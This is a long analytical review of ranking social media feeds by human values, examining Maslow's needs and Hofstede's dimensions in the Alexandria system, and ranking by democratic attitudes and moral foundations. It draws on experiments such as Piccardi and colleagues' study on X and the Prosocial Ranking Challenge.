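| Best earlier model with a fixed list of needs | 9.2% | 7.3% |

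The revision step helps, but the purchase records help far more. The test also can't separate Maslow's contribution from the service list's, because removing the step removes both. A framework built from the service list alone might have worked just as well. The test measures how accurately purchases are predicted, so it doesn't show that people's needs were better met.

PIGEON also applied Maslow's categories rather loosely. For a user who had previously ordered barbecue and visited a cocktail bar, it predicted a "physiological need" for leisure and relaxation after work. An evening out with friends could equally have been classed as a need for love.

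*MultivationBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models recognise motives, applies the expanded hierarchy to behaviour in stories. It uses Maslow's needs as broad labels and another psychologist's 16 basic desires as finer ones. It explicitly does not rely on a strict order of needs, which is reasonable for a labelling test but reduces Maslow's theory to a list of categories.

### Evidence for the needs and for their order

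Maslow based his theory mainly on clinical experience and presented it as a programme for future research. Later studies give fairly good support to his claim that the needs matter, but much less to his claim that they come in order.

The broadest evidence comes from a 2011 study of needs and well-being in 123 countries by Louis Tay and Ed Diener. In a summary from the University of Illinois News Bureau, Diener calls Maslow's theory "largely correct" because people whose needs were fulfilled tended to be happier across cultures worldwide. Different needs were also associated with different types of well-being. These are correlations, and some of them may arise because happiness helps people meet their needs, for example by making it easier to make friends.

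Tay and Diener also found that people could report good relationships and self-actualization when their basic and safety needs were not completely fulfilled. Diener describes this as an important departure from Maslow. It does contradict the view that each need must be fully met before the next can be, but Maslow himself described the average citizen as partly satisfied at every level. The finding is also about which needs people had fulfilled, while Maslow's order is about which of two unmet needs a person wants more. A closer test would measure whether people in severe hunger still care as much about esteem as about food.

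Earlier studies had tried to test the theory's structure. Replication Index's *Maslow’s Hierarchy of Needs* (2023) identifies a 1976 review by Wahba and Bridwell as the most influential article on these studies. The review covered factor-analytic studies, which look for groups of answers that vary together, and ranking studies, which compare the needs by importance. Neither kind gave the theory much support.

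Both methods are poor tests, though. Factor analysis relies on differences between individuals, and Replication Index objects that Maslow proposed a law for everyone. If everybody's needs emerge in the same order, correlations between people's answers won't reveal it. Rankings are hard to interpret because Maslow expected people who have never gone hungry to underrate food, so a well-fed person who puts esteem above food doesn't refute him. The weak results therefore count only modestly against the order, but they leave it with little evidence in its favour.

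Alderfer reduced Maslow's hierarchy to existence, relatedness and growth in 1972. *When the Going Gets Challenging* explains that he thought several needs can be active at once and that people can move down the hierarchy as well as up. In 2010, Kenrick and colleagues proposed a new version based on evolutionary theory, but they did not test Maslow's order. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* places their revision among functional accounts of motivation. Their version gives finding a partner and raising children their own places in the hierarchy. Both are common subjects of posts, but neither has its own label among Maslow's eight.

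A designer can be fairly confident that the needs in Maslow's hierarchy matter for well-being, but has little basis for a rule that always puts lower needs first.

### A post about food and a hungry reader

A need is a state of a person, which psychologists usually measure by asking people how far their needs are fulfilled. *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment* reviews the scales they use. Alexandria's label for biological and physiological needs instead records whether a post reflects "basic survival needs like food, shelter, and sleep". A photograph of a restaurant meal could get the top label of 2 whether the reader has just had dinner or hasn't eaten all day. The model identified posts reflecting these needs very accurately when Kolluri and colleagues compared it with human raters, but this comparison didn't measure the needs of the people reading the posts.

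A post can also express a need without doing anything to meet it. Photographs of somebody else's reunion strongly express belonging, but a lonely reader may feel lonelier after seeing them. A message from a friend about a bus timetable might help more, even though its belonging label would probably be 0.

The weights people chose in Alexandria show that labels meant to capture needs can easily end up capturing tastes. Among the 44 participants with access to the full library, nine raised the weight on biological needs and eight lowered it. Everyone needs food and sleep, so they must have disagreed about whether they wanted to read about them. Another 36 participants had only Maslow's list. Their average weights differed clearly from zero for two of the eight needs, compared with 21 of the 32 values in the group that had Rokeach's list. Users apparently shared no preference for raising or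 lowering most of the needs, either because they disagreed or because they left the sliders alone.

PIGEON comes closer to capturing the reader's state because it uses the time, the place and past purchases. A social media platform would have to go further and infer who is lonely or frightened. Lan and colleagues warn that predicted needs could be used to manipulate people's choices or to aim advertising at their vulnerabilities.

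### Adding needs up or putting them in order

The additive score also discards the order of needs. Suppose a feed contains three posts, each labelled from 0 to 2 on each of Maslow's original five needs, and the user gives every need a weight of 1.

| Post | Physiological | Safety | Love | Esteem | Self-actualization | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Local flood warning | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
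| Choir thanking its volunteers | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The additive score puts the choir first, the flood warning second and the recipe last. A strict lower-needs-first rule sorts by the physiological label and breaks ties by the safety label, then the love label, and so on. It produces the reverse order.

Neither ranking suits a reader whose street is about to flood. The sum puts the choir first because its post expresses three needs at once. The strict rule puts the recipe first because even a weak physiological label outranks the strongest safety label. Under Maslow's theory, the ranking would start from the lowest need that this reader has not largely met. If she has eaten, that need is safety, and the flood warning comes first. A week later, once the water has gone, the choir may deserve the top place. The labels are still the same, so a rule that uses only labels and fixed weights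 can't change the order.

A user could reproduce the strict rule with an additive score by making each weight more than twice the sum of all the weights below it, since labels go up to 2. Weights of 81, 27, 9, 3 and 1 would work for five needs. Kolluri and colleagues let users set weights only between 0.1 and 1, so a user could put at most three needs in strict order, for example with weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. With four needs, the top weight would have to exceed 1.8.

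### What Alexandria kept

The order of Maslow's needs is hardly an issue in the full Alexandria library, because it includes only four of the eight: biological and physiological needs, safety, cognitive needs and transcendence. All eight survived the initial removal of values that don't suit single posts, but Kolluri and colleagues then merged values whose labels tended to occur together, which left only these four. (The paper lists six Maslow values in its text but eight in its table.)

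The full library no longer includes Maslow's labels for love and esteem, the middle of the original hierarchy, or his self-actualization, although "Self actualization, personal growth" remains, credited to the study of Weibo. The merging was based on which labels appear together in posts, which doesn't show that the underlying needs are the same. Posts about being admired may often also be about success, but a person can succeed without being admired. Someone using the full library to see more posts about belonging now has to look under a name from another list, such as Rokeach's "True friendship".

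## Hofstede's cultural dimensions applied to single posts

Hofstede derived his dimensions from national averages, and they describe countries, whereas Maslow's needs apply to individuals. Kolluri and colleagues included Hofstede's dimensions in Alexandria, so a language model has to look for a property of whole societies in a single post.

### How Hofstede derived the dimensions

IBM surveyed its staff around the world twice over four years and collected more than 100,000 questionnaires. Hofstede, who worked for the company, kept only the data that stayed stable across both surveys. He averaged the answers to each question by country, then looked for questions whose averages tended to rise and fall together across countries, since these could belong to the same dimension. The unit of analysis is the country, so a thousand Swedish respondents become one data point.

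The IBM answers gave him four dimensions, and he later added two from other surveys.

| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People accept unequal power | People expect more equal power |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Ambiguity makes people uneasy, and they want rules | People are comfortable with ambiguity |
| Individualism–collectivism | People look after themselves and their immediate family | People belong to close groups and owe them loyalty |
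| Masculinity–femininity | Achievement, assertiveness, material success | Cooperation, modesty, quality of life |
| Long-term–short-term orientation | Future rewards, perseverance, thrift | Tradition, immediate results |
| Indulgence–restraint | People are fairly free to enjoy themselves | Strict norms hold desires in check |

While on leave from IBM to teach at a business school in Lausanne, Hofstede put some of the questions he had asked IBM staff to 362 managers from about 30 countries, none of whom worked for IBM. In *Dimensions do not exist* (2002), his reply to a critic, he recalls that the main differences between countries appeared again. These managers all answered in English, whereas IBM staff had answered in their own languages, so translation couldn't explain the differences.

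### What national dimensions add

Schwartz's questionnaire measures a person's priorities, but not what the people around her treat as normal. A student who calls her professor by his first name may care about authority as much as a student who would never dare to, and their universities may expect different things. Power distance is a way to compare societies on these expectations, which a list of personal priorities can miss.

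Hofstede's main evidence is that his scores correlate with other facts about countries. In 1980 he reported about 90 significant correlations with outside data, such as income inequality and the share of their budgets that wealthy countries spend on aid. By 2001 the count had passed 400. This count leaves out comparisons that found no significant correlation, and many of the 400 may share a cause such as national wealth. Hofstede accepts that a hidden third factor may explain a correlation and doesn't claim that his scores show causation.

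A labelling system could use a country's power distance score to interpret a post without needing a "power distance" label. If a post describes calling a professor by their first name, for example, the model could consider whether this is routine or daring where the author lives. The label would still be for a value such as respect for authority.

### McSweeney's attack and Hofstede's reply

McSweeney (2002), in *Hofstede's Identification of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences*, called Hofstede's work a triumph of faith and a failure of analysis. In his reply, Hofstede grouped most of the objections into three old criticisms: surveys are a poor way to measure culture, the staff of one company can't represent a nation, and the data are out of date. McSweeney also accused him of treating national culture as the only cause of what people in a country do.

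Hofstede defends surveying a single company, IBM, on the grounds that measuring differences between countries requires comparable groups rather than representative ones. IBM's staff were unusually well matched from country to country. This argument works only if IBM employees differed from their compatriots in roughly the same way everywhere. If a job at IBM was ordinary in one country and a privilege in another, the comparison mixes nationality with social class. His best defence is that the scores also correlate with results from representative national samples.

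Hofstede's answer on the age of the data is weaker. He assumes the dimensions have centuries-old roots and points to recent replications, but he adds that different replications confirm different dimensions. He flatly denies the charge about causes, arguing that in many practical cases economic, political or institutional factors explain more than culture does.

Hofstede also describes the dimensions as constructs and says researchers should drop any that no longer help to explain and predict behaviour. By that standard, a designer who uses a dimension to sort posts needs evidence that it is useful for that task, even if it helps to explain countries' aid budgets.

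### Which dimensions have survived

Michael Minkov, who worked with Hofstede in later years, has revised much of the model. The individualism–collectivism dimension has held up best. *A revision of Hofstede’s individualism-collectivism dimension* redefines it in terms of the cultural differences between rich and developing countries, using new data from 52,974 people in 56 countries.

Long-term orientation has fared less well. In *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*, Minkov, Bond and colleagues (2018) think it captures a real contrast between East Asia and both Africa and Latin America, and that this contrast is strongly linked to educational achievement. But they find that its parts don't fit together theoretically. They propose replacing it with flexibility versus monumentalism, roughly whether a culture encourages a modest, adaptable self or a proud, unchanging one.

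Uncertainty avoidance and masculinity–femininity are the most doubtful of Hofstede's dimensions. In *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, Minkov and Kaasa (2021) used work-related questions, as Hofstede had, and large samples from many nations, but found neither dimension. They attribute this to the logic of the dimensions rather than to the data. However, *A replication of Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance dimension across nationally representative samples* used European Social Survey data from 2010 and produced scores that correlate at 0.81 with Hofstede's originals. The match is close but covers only 17 countries in a survey of Europe and Israel, so the dimension may hold there and still fail worldwide.

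Alexandria's final library contains nine labels from Hofstede's dimensions. Three of them (uncertainty avoidance, masculinity and femininity) belong to dimensions that Minkov and Kaasa reject, and two more belong to the dimension that Minkov and colleagues would replace.

### How a pattern between countries can vanish inside them

Even a sound national dimension may not apply to individuals. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals, or single texts, from patterns that hold between groups.

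Suppose twelve people in three countries rate, from 1 to 5, how stressed they are at work and how strongly they believe in obeying company rules. Hofstede's measure of uncertainty avoidance includes both topics. Each cell gives the stress rating first and the rules rating second.

| Country | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
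| B | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| C | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |

The national averages rise together, so stress and belief in rules correlate perfectly between the countries, but within each country they don't correlate at all. In country C, half of the most stressed people rate their belief in rules 5 and half rate it 3, as do the least stressed. A researcher could fairly combine the two ratings into one score for countries, but the combined score would be misleading for individuals, because two people in country B both average 3 even though one is a relaxed believer in rules and the other is a stressed sceptic.

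In *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, Brewer and Venaik (2014) examine Hofstede's dimensions and those of GLOBE, another large study of national cultures. They find that scales which correlate between nations don't correlate in the same way between individuals or organisations. *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models* concludes that the national scores can't be used to characterise individuals or sub-groups within a country, which makes them doubtful for marketing to individual consumers. The same doubt applies to feed ranking, which also serves individuals.

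Hofstede himself wrote, with Minkov in 2011, that his dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals". Researchers and teachers continued to apply them to individuals, a mistake that Brewer and Venaik criticised in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions* (2012).

Nationality is also a poor predictor of any one person's values. McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw*, cites Hofstede's own figure that nationality accounts for 4.2% of the variance in the answers, and a later recalculation of 2 to 4%. (In the invented example, it accounts for 40%.) At 4.2%, the typical (root mean square) difference between two people from the same country is about 98% of the difference between two people drawn from the whole sample.

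National averages can still be useful despite this small share, because individual differences largely cancel out in a big group. With 400 respondents per country, the sampling error of a country's average would be only about a quarter of its typical distance from the overall average. So Hofstede can be right about countries even though his scores are almost useless for guessing what one user wants.

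Hofstede's later research suggests that his findings depend on the level of analysis. In the 1980s he and his colleagues compared 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands. They expected the units to differ in values but found only weak differences there, and strong ones in everyday practices. If the pattern changed that much between nations and organisations, a designer has little reason to expect it to hold for single posts.

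### From a national score to a post's label

A platform would commit the fallacy most directly by using a country's score in place of information about the user, for example by ranking collectivist posts higher for everyone in a country that scores high on collectivism. Nationality explains little of the variation in users' tastes, so the platform would consistently overestimate many people's interest in those posts.

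A subtler form of this error occurs when a label combines ideas that correlate only in national averages. Suppose a designer defines uncertainty avoidance as "stress and attachment to rules". A post whose author lies awake worrying about work and a post telling neighbours to follow the recycling rules would both score high. A user who raises the label's weight because she likes orderly people will also see more anxious posts, even though her liking for order has nothing to do with anxiety.

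Alexandria's definition of long-term orientation comes from the literature but is still hard to apply to a single post. Alexandria defines long-term orientation as a society's focus on "future rewards and perseverance", and short-term orientation by tradition, immediate outcomes and "steadfastness". Perseverance and steadfastness are near synonyms, yet they sit at opposite poles, so a post about a baker who has made the same bread for forty years could reasonably get a 2 for both. *Diversity in Groups*, a textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, associates the short-term pole with quick results and unrestrained spending, which would exclude the baker. A researcher comparing nations can check whether these elements occur together, but a model can't check this from one post, so its label depends on which element it gives the most weight.

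Labelling posts with Hofstede's terms can be reasonably defended. In a chapter for BBVA OpenMind (2011), Hofstede wrote that many values are unconscious, so researchers can only infer them from what people do, including how they answer questionnaires. Writing a post is also something people do, so it may be evidence of their values too. If a definition contains one clear idea, such as putting the family's wishes before one's own, a model can detect that idea without assumptions about countries. This avoids the ecological fallacy, but the designer can no longer rely on Hofstede's evidence, because 400 correlations between nations don't show that the label is useful for a post. Those correlations would become relevant again if someone averaged the labels over many posts from each country and compared the countries.

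Tests of language models have a similar problem. An evaluator could give a model Hofstede's questionnaire, convert its answers into dimension scores and look for the country with the closest scores. But each score combines questions whose average answers are correlated across countries, and a single model's answers need not follow the same pattern. Comparing the model with each country question by question would avoid assuming that they do.

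### Definitions that point the wrong way

Kolluri and colleagues edited the definitions only lightly, to respect their original intent. Hofstede's therefore still describe values at the national level, and four of the nine definitions from his dimensions mention society or societies. All 14 entries on the Hofstede list passed the filter for values that a single post can express, while the same filter cut a list written for Reddit from 29 entries to nine.

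Two of the definitions also don't match their labels. "Individualism" is defined as "The degree to which individuals are integrated into groups", which describes the whole dimension, and a high degree of integration is collectivism. "Uncertainty avoidance" is defined as "Society's tolerance for ambiguity and unexpected events", which describes the opposite pole, since a society that tolerates ambiguity has low uncertainty avoidance. Both definitions appeared in the 2025 preprint by Kolluri and colleagues and remain in the version published in 2026.

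The model receives each value's name and definition, which conflict for these two values. The posts and labels below are invented.

| Post | Value | Label if the model follows the name | Label if it follows the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I left the family firm and now I answer to nobody" | Individualism | 2 | 0 |
| "Thirty of us eat at my grandmother's every Sunday" | Individualism | 0 | 2 |
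| "Read the evacuation plan before you need it" | Uncertainty avoidance | 2 | 0 |
| "No bookings, no map, best holiday of my life" | Uncertainty avoidance | 0 | 2 |

If the model always followed the definition, a user could notice the problem and reverse the slider. A model that followed the name for some posts and the definition for others would be harder to correct. The model could also treat "degree" as a topic and give both the family firm and the Sunday lunch a 2, because both posts concern a person's place in a group. The slider would then control how much the user reads about families, regardless of what the posts say about them.

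It is unknown how often any of this happens. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind Alexandria, was presumably trained on enough uses of the word "individualism" to apply its usual meaning some of the time, even when given a bad definition. Kolluri and colleagues compared the model with human raters on 12 values, but only two, long-term orientation and restraint, came from Hofstede's list, and they had the lowest accuracy of the 12. The raters also saw the same definitions as the model, so if both had followed a reversed definition, their agreement would have counted as success.

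A direct test would take little work. The same few hundred posts could be labelled using a dimension's name alone, its definition alone and both together, to see which labels change. Better definitions are also easy to write. Individualism could be defined as "The post presents independence from groups as a good thing", and uncertainty avoidance as "The post favours clear rules and predictability over ambiguity". Each definition refers to the post and makes clear which pole gets the high label.

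The definition of "Masculinity" follows Hofstede (a preference for achievement, assertiveness and material success), but users may take the name to mean posts about manliness. Of the 44 participants with the full library, 15 lowered it and six raised it. Participants could see the definition, so some of those who lowered it may have been rejecting boasts about money, and others something quite different.

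Alexandria also lacks indulgence, which disappeared when Kolluri and colleagues merged overlapping values, though it keeps the opposite pole, restraint. A user who wants more indulgent posts can only set a negative weight on restraint, which moves restrained posts down without favouring indulgent ones over the rest.

### What people did with the Hofstede list

In the experiment by Kolluri and colleagues, 33 participants re-ranked their X feeds using only the Hofstede list. The average weight they gave differed clearly from zero for nine of the list's 14 entries, which looks like a good result for dimensions meant to describe national cultures.

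But four of the 14 values (Equality, Freedom, Family Security and A World at Peace) come from Rokeach's survey, though both the preprint and the published paper list them under Hofstede's name. The error doesn't affect the labels, since each value has its own definition, but it does affect the comparison between lists. Participants with a single list gave A World at Peace an average weight of 0.62, Freedom 0.57 and Equality 0.50, all with margins of error that exclude zero. These three are almost certainly among the nine, so the nine include at most six of the ten values that do come from Hofstede.

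The participants also gave positive average weights to both individualism (0.36) and collectivism (0.40). As national scores these are opposite ends of one scale, so no country can be high on both, but a reader can enjoy both stories of people striking out alone and stories of close families. The faulty definition could also explain the weights, because anyone who read it literally would have thought both sliders were about belonging to groups. The average weights can't distinguish between these explanations, but repeating the experiment with a corrected definition could.

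## Ranking by a few moral or democratic values

Alexandria included all of Hofstede's dimensions, although nobody had tested how ranking by each one affects readers. Some researchers instead choose one value that they can justify in public, take a scale that social scientists have already tested, and measure whether ranking by it changes the feed's readers. They give no weight to any other human value.

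The best-developed case concerns democracy. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) set out to reduce partisan animosity, meaning hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. They justify this goal on the grounds that over 80% of the members of both main American parties worry about growing division, and that animosity makes it harder to deal with public problems. They present their work as proof that the method works and expect later systems to balance several values. So the argument for ranking by only a few values is largely an argument for testing each value before adding the next.

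### From a survey scale to a ranking rule

An objective function is the quantity that an algorithm is designed to maximize or minimize. Jia and colleagues call theirs a societal objective function because they build it from an established social science measure. To turn the measure into a ranking, they follow the steps Bernstein and colleagues recommend, with experts and the model rating posts using the same instructions.

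The scale has eight variables and comes from Voelkel and colleagues, who tested 25 ways of reducing anti-democratic attitudes on 32,059 people. For each variable, the table gives a shortened survey item and the agreement between GPT-4's and the experts' ratings of posts. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Variable | What the survey asks | Alpha |
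|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | How warmly do you feel towards the other party? | 0.81 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Should your party reject election results if it loses? | -0.09 |
| Support for partisan violence | Is violence justified if the other party wins more races? | 0.73 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Would you vote for a candidate of your party who said it should reject a defeat? | 0.32 |
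| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Should representatives of both parties work together? | 0.69 |
| Social distrust | Can most people be trusted? | 0.61 |
| Social distance | Would you be comfortable with close friends from the other party? | 0.69 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Was the other party's president lawfully elected? | 0.51 |

(The paper's own table prints the items for cooperation, distrust and distance beside the wrong variables.)

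These questions measure people's attitudes, so Jia and colleagues adapted them to rate how far a post would promote each attitude in its audience, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). This requires predicting a post's effect on readers as well as identifying the values it expresses, although the instructions mostly direct the rater to features of the text such as name-calling. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24, and the feed shows posts with the lowest totals first. This is the usual additive score with the same negative weight on every label.

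Two members of the team rated 405 political posts from public Facebook pages and agreed closely (alpha 0.895). On 200 held-out posts, GPT-4's totals put the posts in much the same order as the experts' did, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The two sets of totals differed by about 1.2 points on average.

The results for individual variables are less reassuring. The experts gave 99% of the test posts the lowest rating, 1, for undemocratic practices. GPT-4 matched the experts on only 72.5% of posts and rated more than a quarter too high, so giving every post a 1 would have been more accurate. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such posts and argue that it hardly affects the overall ranking. The prompt's wording may also contribute, because name-calling or emotion alone is enough for a 2, as in the partisan violence prompt.

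Emotional posts can therefore collect points on several variables. Suppose one post angrily complains that officials left a town's water poisoned for a year, and another calmly proposes closing polling stations where the other party is strong. Because of its emotion, the angry post gets a 2 on each of animosity, undemocratic practices and violence, and it totals 11 if its other five ratings are 1. The calm proposal, like a calm endorsement of violence, fits none of the rating descriptions. Even if the model gives it a 3 for undemocratic practices and a 1 for everything else, it totals 10 and ranks above the complaint about the water.

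### Jia and colleagues' experiments on a mock feed

The first experiment, in March 2023, used the experts' ratings. The researchers randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to one of six versions of a mock site with 60 political posts, or to no feed. Participants then rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), which the researchers reversed so that higher numbers mean more animosity. The table compares each condition with a feed ranked by engagement.

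| Condition | Difference in animosity | p |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | -8.07 | <0.001 |
| Anti-democratic posts moved down | -4.97 | 0.02 |
| Newest posts first | -4.82 | 0.02 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | -4.48 | 0.04 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | -3.21 | 0.10 |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | -0.95 | 0.65 |

Moving anti-democratic posts down worked about as well as showing the newest posts first. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that engagement ranking may be the main problem. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this. On Twitter, tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm expressed 0.24 standard deviations more out-group animosity than the newest tweets. A platform that wants less animosity could therefore stop ranking posts and show the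 newest first. The argument for a societal objective function is that a platform with far more posts than anyone can read will probably want to rank them somehow.

The first experiment also provides weaker evidence than its reported p-values indicate. Jia and colleagues say they used a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to account for multiple comparisons, but the printed p-values match uncorrected tests. With a correction for all 21 comparisons in their table, neither moving posts down nor replacing them would differ significantly from engagement ranking.

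The replication in June 2023 is better evidence. It had 558 participants and only three conditions: engagement ranking, ranking by the experts' labels and ranking by GPT-4's labels. Animosity averaged 74.8 under engagement ranking, 69.0 with the experts' labels and 69.3 with GPT-4's, and both reductions were significant after correction. GPT-4's mistakes on individual variables evidently didn't prevent the reduction.

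Time on the feed didn't differ significantly in either experiment. But the participants were paid and the researchers had asked them to read 60 posts, so the result is weak evidence of whether people would come back the next day. Participants who saw content warnings were more likely to feel that the site threatened free speech, a drawback that the other two methods avoided. Support for undemocratic practices, the attitude closest to the public justification, didn't change under any feed.

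### A week on X

People on a real platform see political posts mixed with other content, and they have their own histories with the accounts they follow. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the eight variables on X during the 2024 American election campaign. *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025).

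The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which identified the political posts and counted how many of the eight attitudes each one expressed. Posts with four or more counted as anti-democratic, so a post that endorsed violence but expressed only two other attitudes was not moved.

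The study lasted ten days. For the first three the extension changed nothing. For the next seven it altered the feeds of the treatment groups in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group:

- In the reduced-exposure experiment (727 people), the extension pushed anti-democratic posts far down the feed. Participants saw 91.2% fewer of them than the control group.
- In the increased-exposure experiment (529 people), it inserted anti-democratic posts from other participants' feeds that agreed with the reader's politics. Participants saw 23.1% more of them.

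The day after the study ended, people with reduced exposure felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People with increased exposure felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Northeastern University's summary of the *Science* version also gives about two points in each direction. The effects did not differ clearly between Democrats and Republicans.

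Finding effects in both directions makes the causal claim much stronger, since few other explanations would predict warmer feelings in one experiment and colder feelings in the other. The sizes of the effects are harder to interpret, because a 23% increase in exposure changed people's feelings about as much as a 91% decrease. Posts from the reader's own side that attack the other party may have an especially strong effect, or the two true effects may differ in size and the wide intervals around the estimates may hide the difference.

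The extension also placed short surveys in the feed. Participants with reduced exposure reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and increased exposure raised both by similar amounts. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth to about three years of the national trend in polarization. This comparison is useful for judging the size of the change, but it doesn't show how long the change lasts.

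The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares, but they had chosen the sample size to detect changes in warmth, so they could have missed a real effect on these measures. In the reduced-exposure experiment, participants reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A fall of more than a third would matter to a platform if it were real.

An earlier experiment on Facebook suggests that the content of posts matters more than their source. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that greatly reducing the posts people saw from politically like-minded sources also reduced the uncivil posts they saw, but did not measurably change polarization. Like-minded friends may post mostly about dogs and gardens, so demoting them also demotes many posts that aren't hostile.

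### Six months and five rankers

The largest later test came out of a competition. In January 2024, the Center for Human-Compatible AI offered $60,000 in prizes for ranking algorithms that might do some social good (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2024). Stray, Baker and colleagues tested three winners and two algorithms of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). The test followed 9,386 American desktop users for six months around the 2024 election.

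None of the five used the anti-democratic attitudes scale, so this tests the general approach but does not replicate the work of Piccardi and colleagues.

| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, outrage and similar content | -0.042 |
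| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that break party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | -0.044 |

Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the platforms' own rankings. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and about the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the X experiment, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party there. Part of the 1.5 degrees comes from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which not everybody would count as an improvement.

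The result is also fragile. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and polarization only narrowly passed the usual 5% threshold. If none of the rankers had any effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. However, the researchers had announced the pooled analysis in advance, and the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction (though they share a control group). The researchers expect a larger effect if a whole platform made the change, because they couldn't alter feeds on phones and because people might start writing posts to suit the new ranking, but nobody has tested this.

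Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so at least one platform could apparently change its ranking without users spending less time there. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other party, well-being and news knowledge showed no significant change, and even the ranker that added news didn't measurably increase news knowledge.

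In the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Budak, a member of the team, lists constructing outcome measures and relying on toxicity scores among the project's difficulties. Toxicity scores, like Jia and colleagues' instructions, can penalise a harsh tone regardless of what the author is angry about.

### Moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory offers a short list with a wider reach than democratic attitudes. Jonathan Haidt, an American psychologist, and his colleagues developed it from 2004 onwards to describe the concerns behind moral judgements. The original list has five:

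- Care: protecting others from suffering.
- Fairness: justice, rights and honest dealing.
- Loyalty: standing by one's group.
- Authority: respect for legitimate leaders and traditions.
- Sanctity: avoiding what is degrading or impure.

Haidt and his colleagues assume that moral judgement usually starts with a quick intuition and reasons come afterwards. They also assume that there are several kinds of moral intuition, so no single principle, such as preventing harm, can replace the rest. They call the foundations innate, meaning that evolution prepared people to acquire them and cultures then develop them in different ways.

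A list of values can favour one political side even if it seems neutral. In surveys that Graham, Haidt and Nosek published in 2009, American liberals based their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew more evenly on all five moral foundations. A platform might well choose care and fairness because hardly anyone objects to them, but that list would suit liberals better.

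Designers who want to label posts by moral foundation can train on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Hoover and colleagues released in 2020. It contains 35,108 tweets on subjects such as Black Lives Matter, the 2016 election and Hurricane Sandy. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet, using separate labels for praising a virtue, such as care, and for condemning the matching vice, such as harm. If a designer merges the two into one "care" label, a user who gives that label more weight will get furious posts about cruelty as well as gentle ones about nursing. Jia and colleagues' scale would probably rank the furious posts lower, so two short, reasonable lists of values can move the same post in opposite directions.

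Fairness had a similar problem. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari and colleagues used data from 25 populations to divide it into equality and proportionality. A post calling for equal pay for everyone and a post calling for more pay for those who work hardest both appeal to fairness, but the revised list of six foundations puts the first under equality and the second under proportionality.

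Critics question whether the foundations are as distinct as the theory implies. In 2020, Iurino and Saucier examined answers to the original questionnaire from 27 countries and did not find the expected five-factor structure. Other researchers have found that two broad groups, one of care and fairness and one of the remaining three, describe people's answers about as simply as five foundations do. If loyalty, authority and sanctity mostly rise and fall together, a platform gains little by estimating a separate weight for each from a questionnaire. But this evidence concerns people's answers, not the content of posts. A post about saluting the flag is still easy to tell from one about forbidden food, even if the same readers approve of both.

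### Whether one value can be impartial

The political pattern in the moral foundations raises the question of whether the democratic scale also treats the parties unequally. Its survey items come in matching pairs, one item for each party, and the experiments found no clear difference in effect between Democratic and Republican readers. If one party's authors write more posts that meet the definition, the ranking will still demote that party's posts more often, even when it applies the same rule to both. A platform could check this by counting demotions on each side, but people would still disagree about whether a biased rule or unequal behaviour caused any difference.

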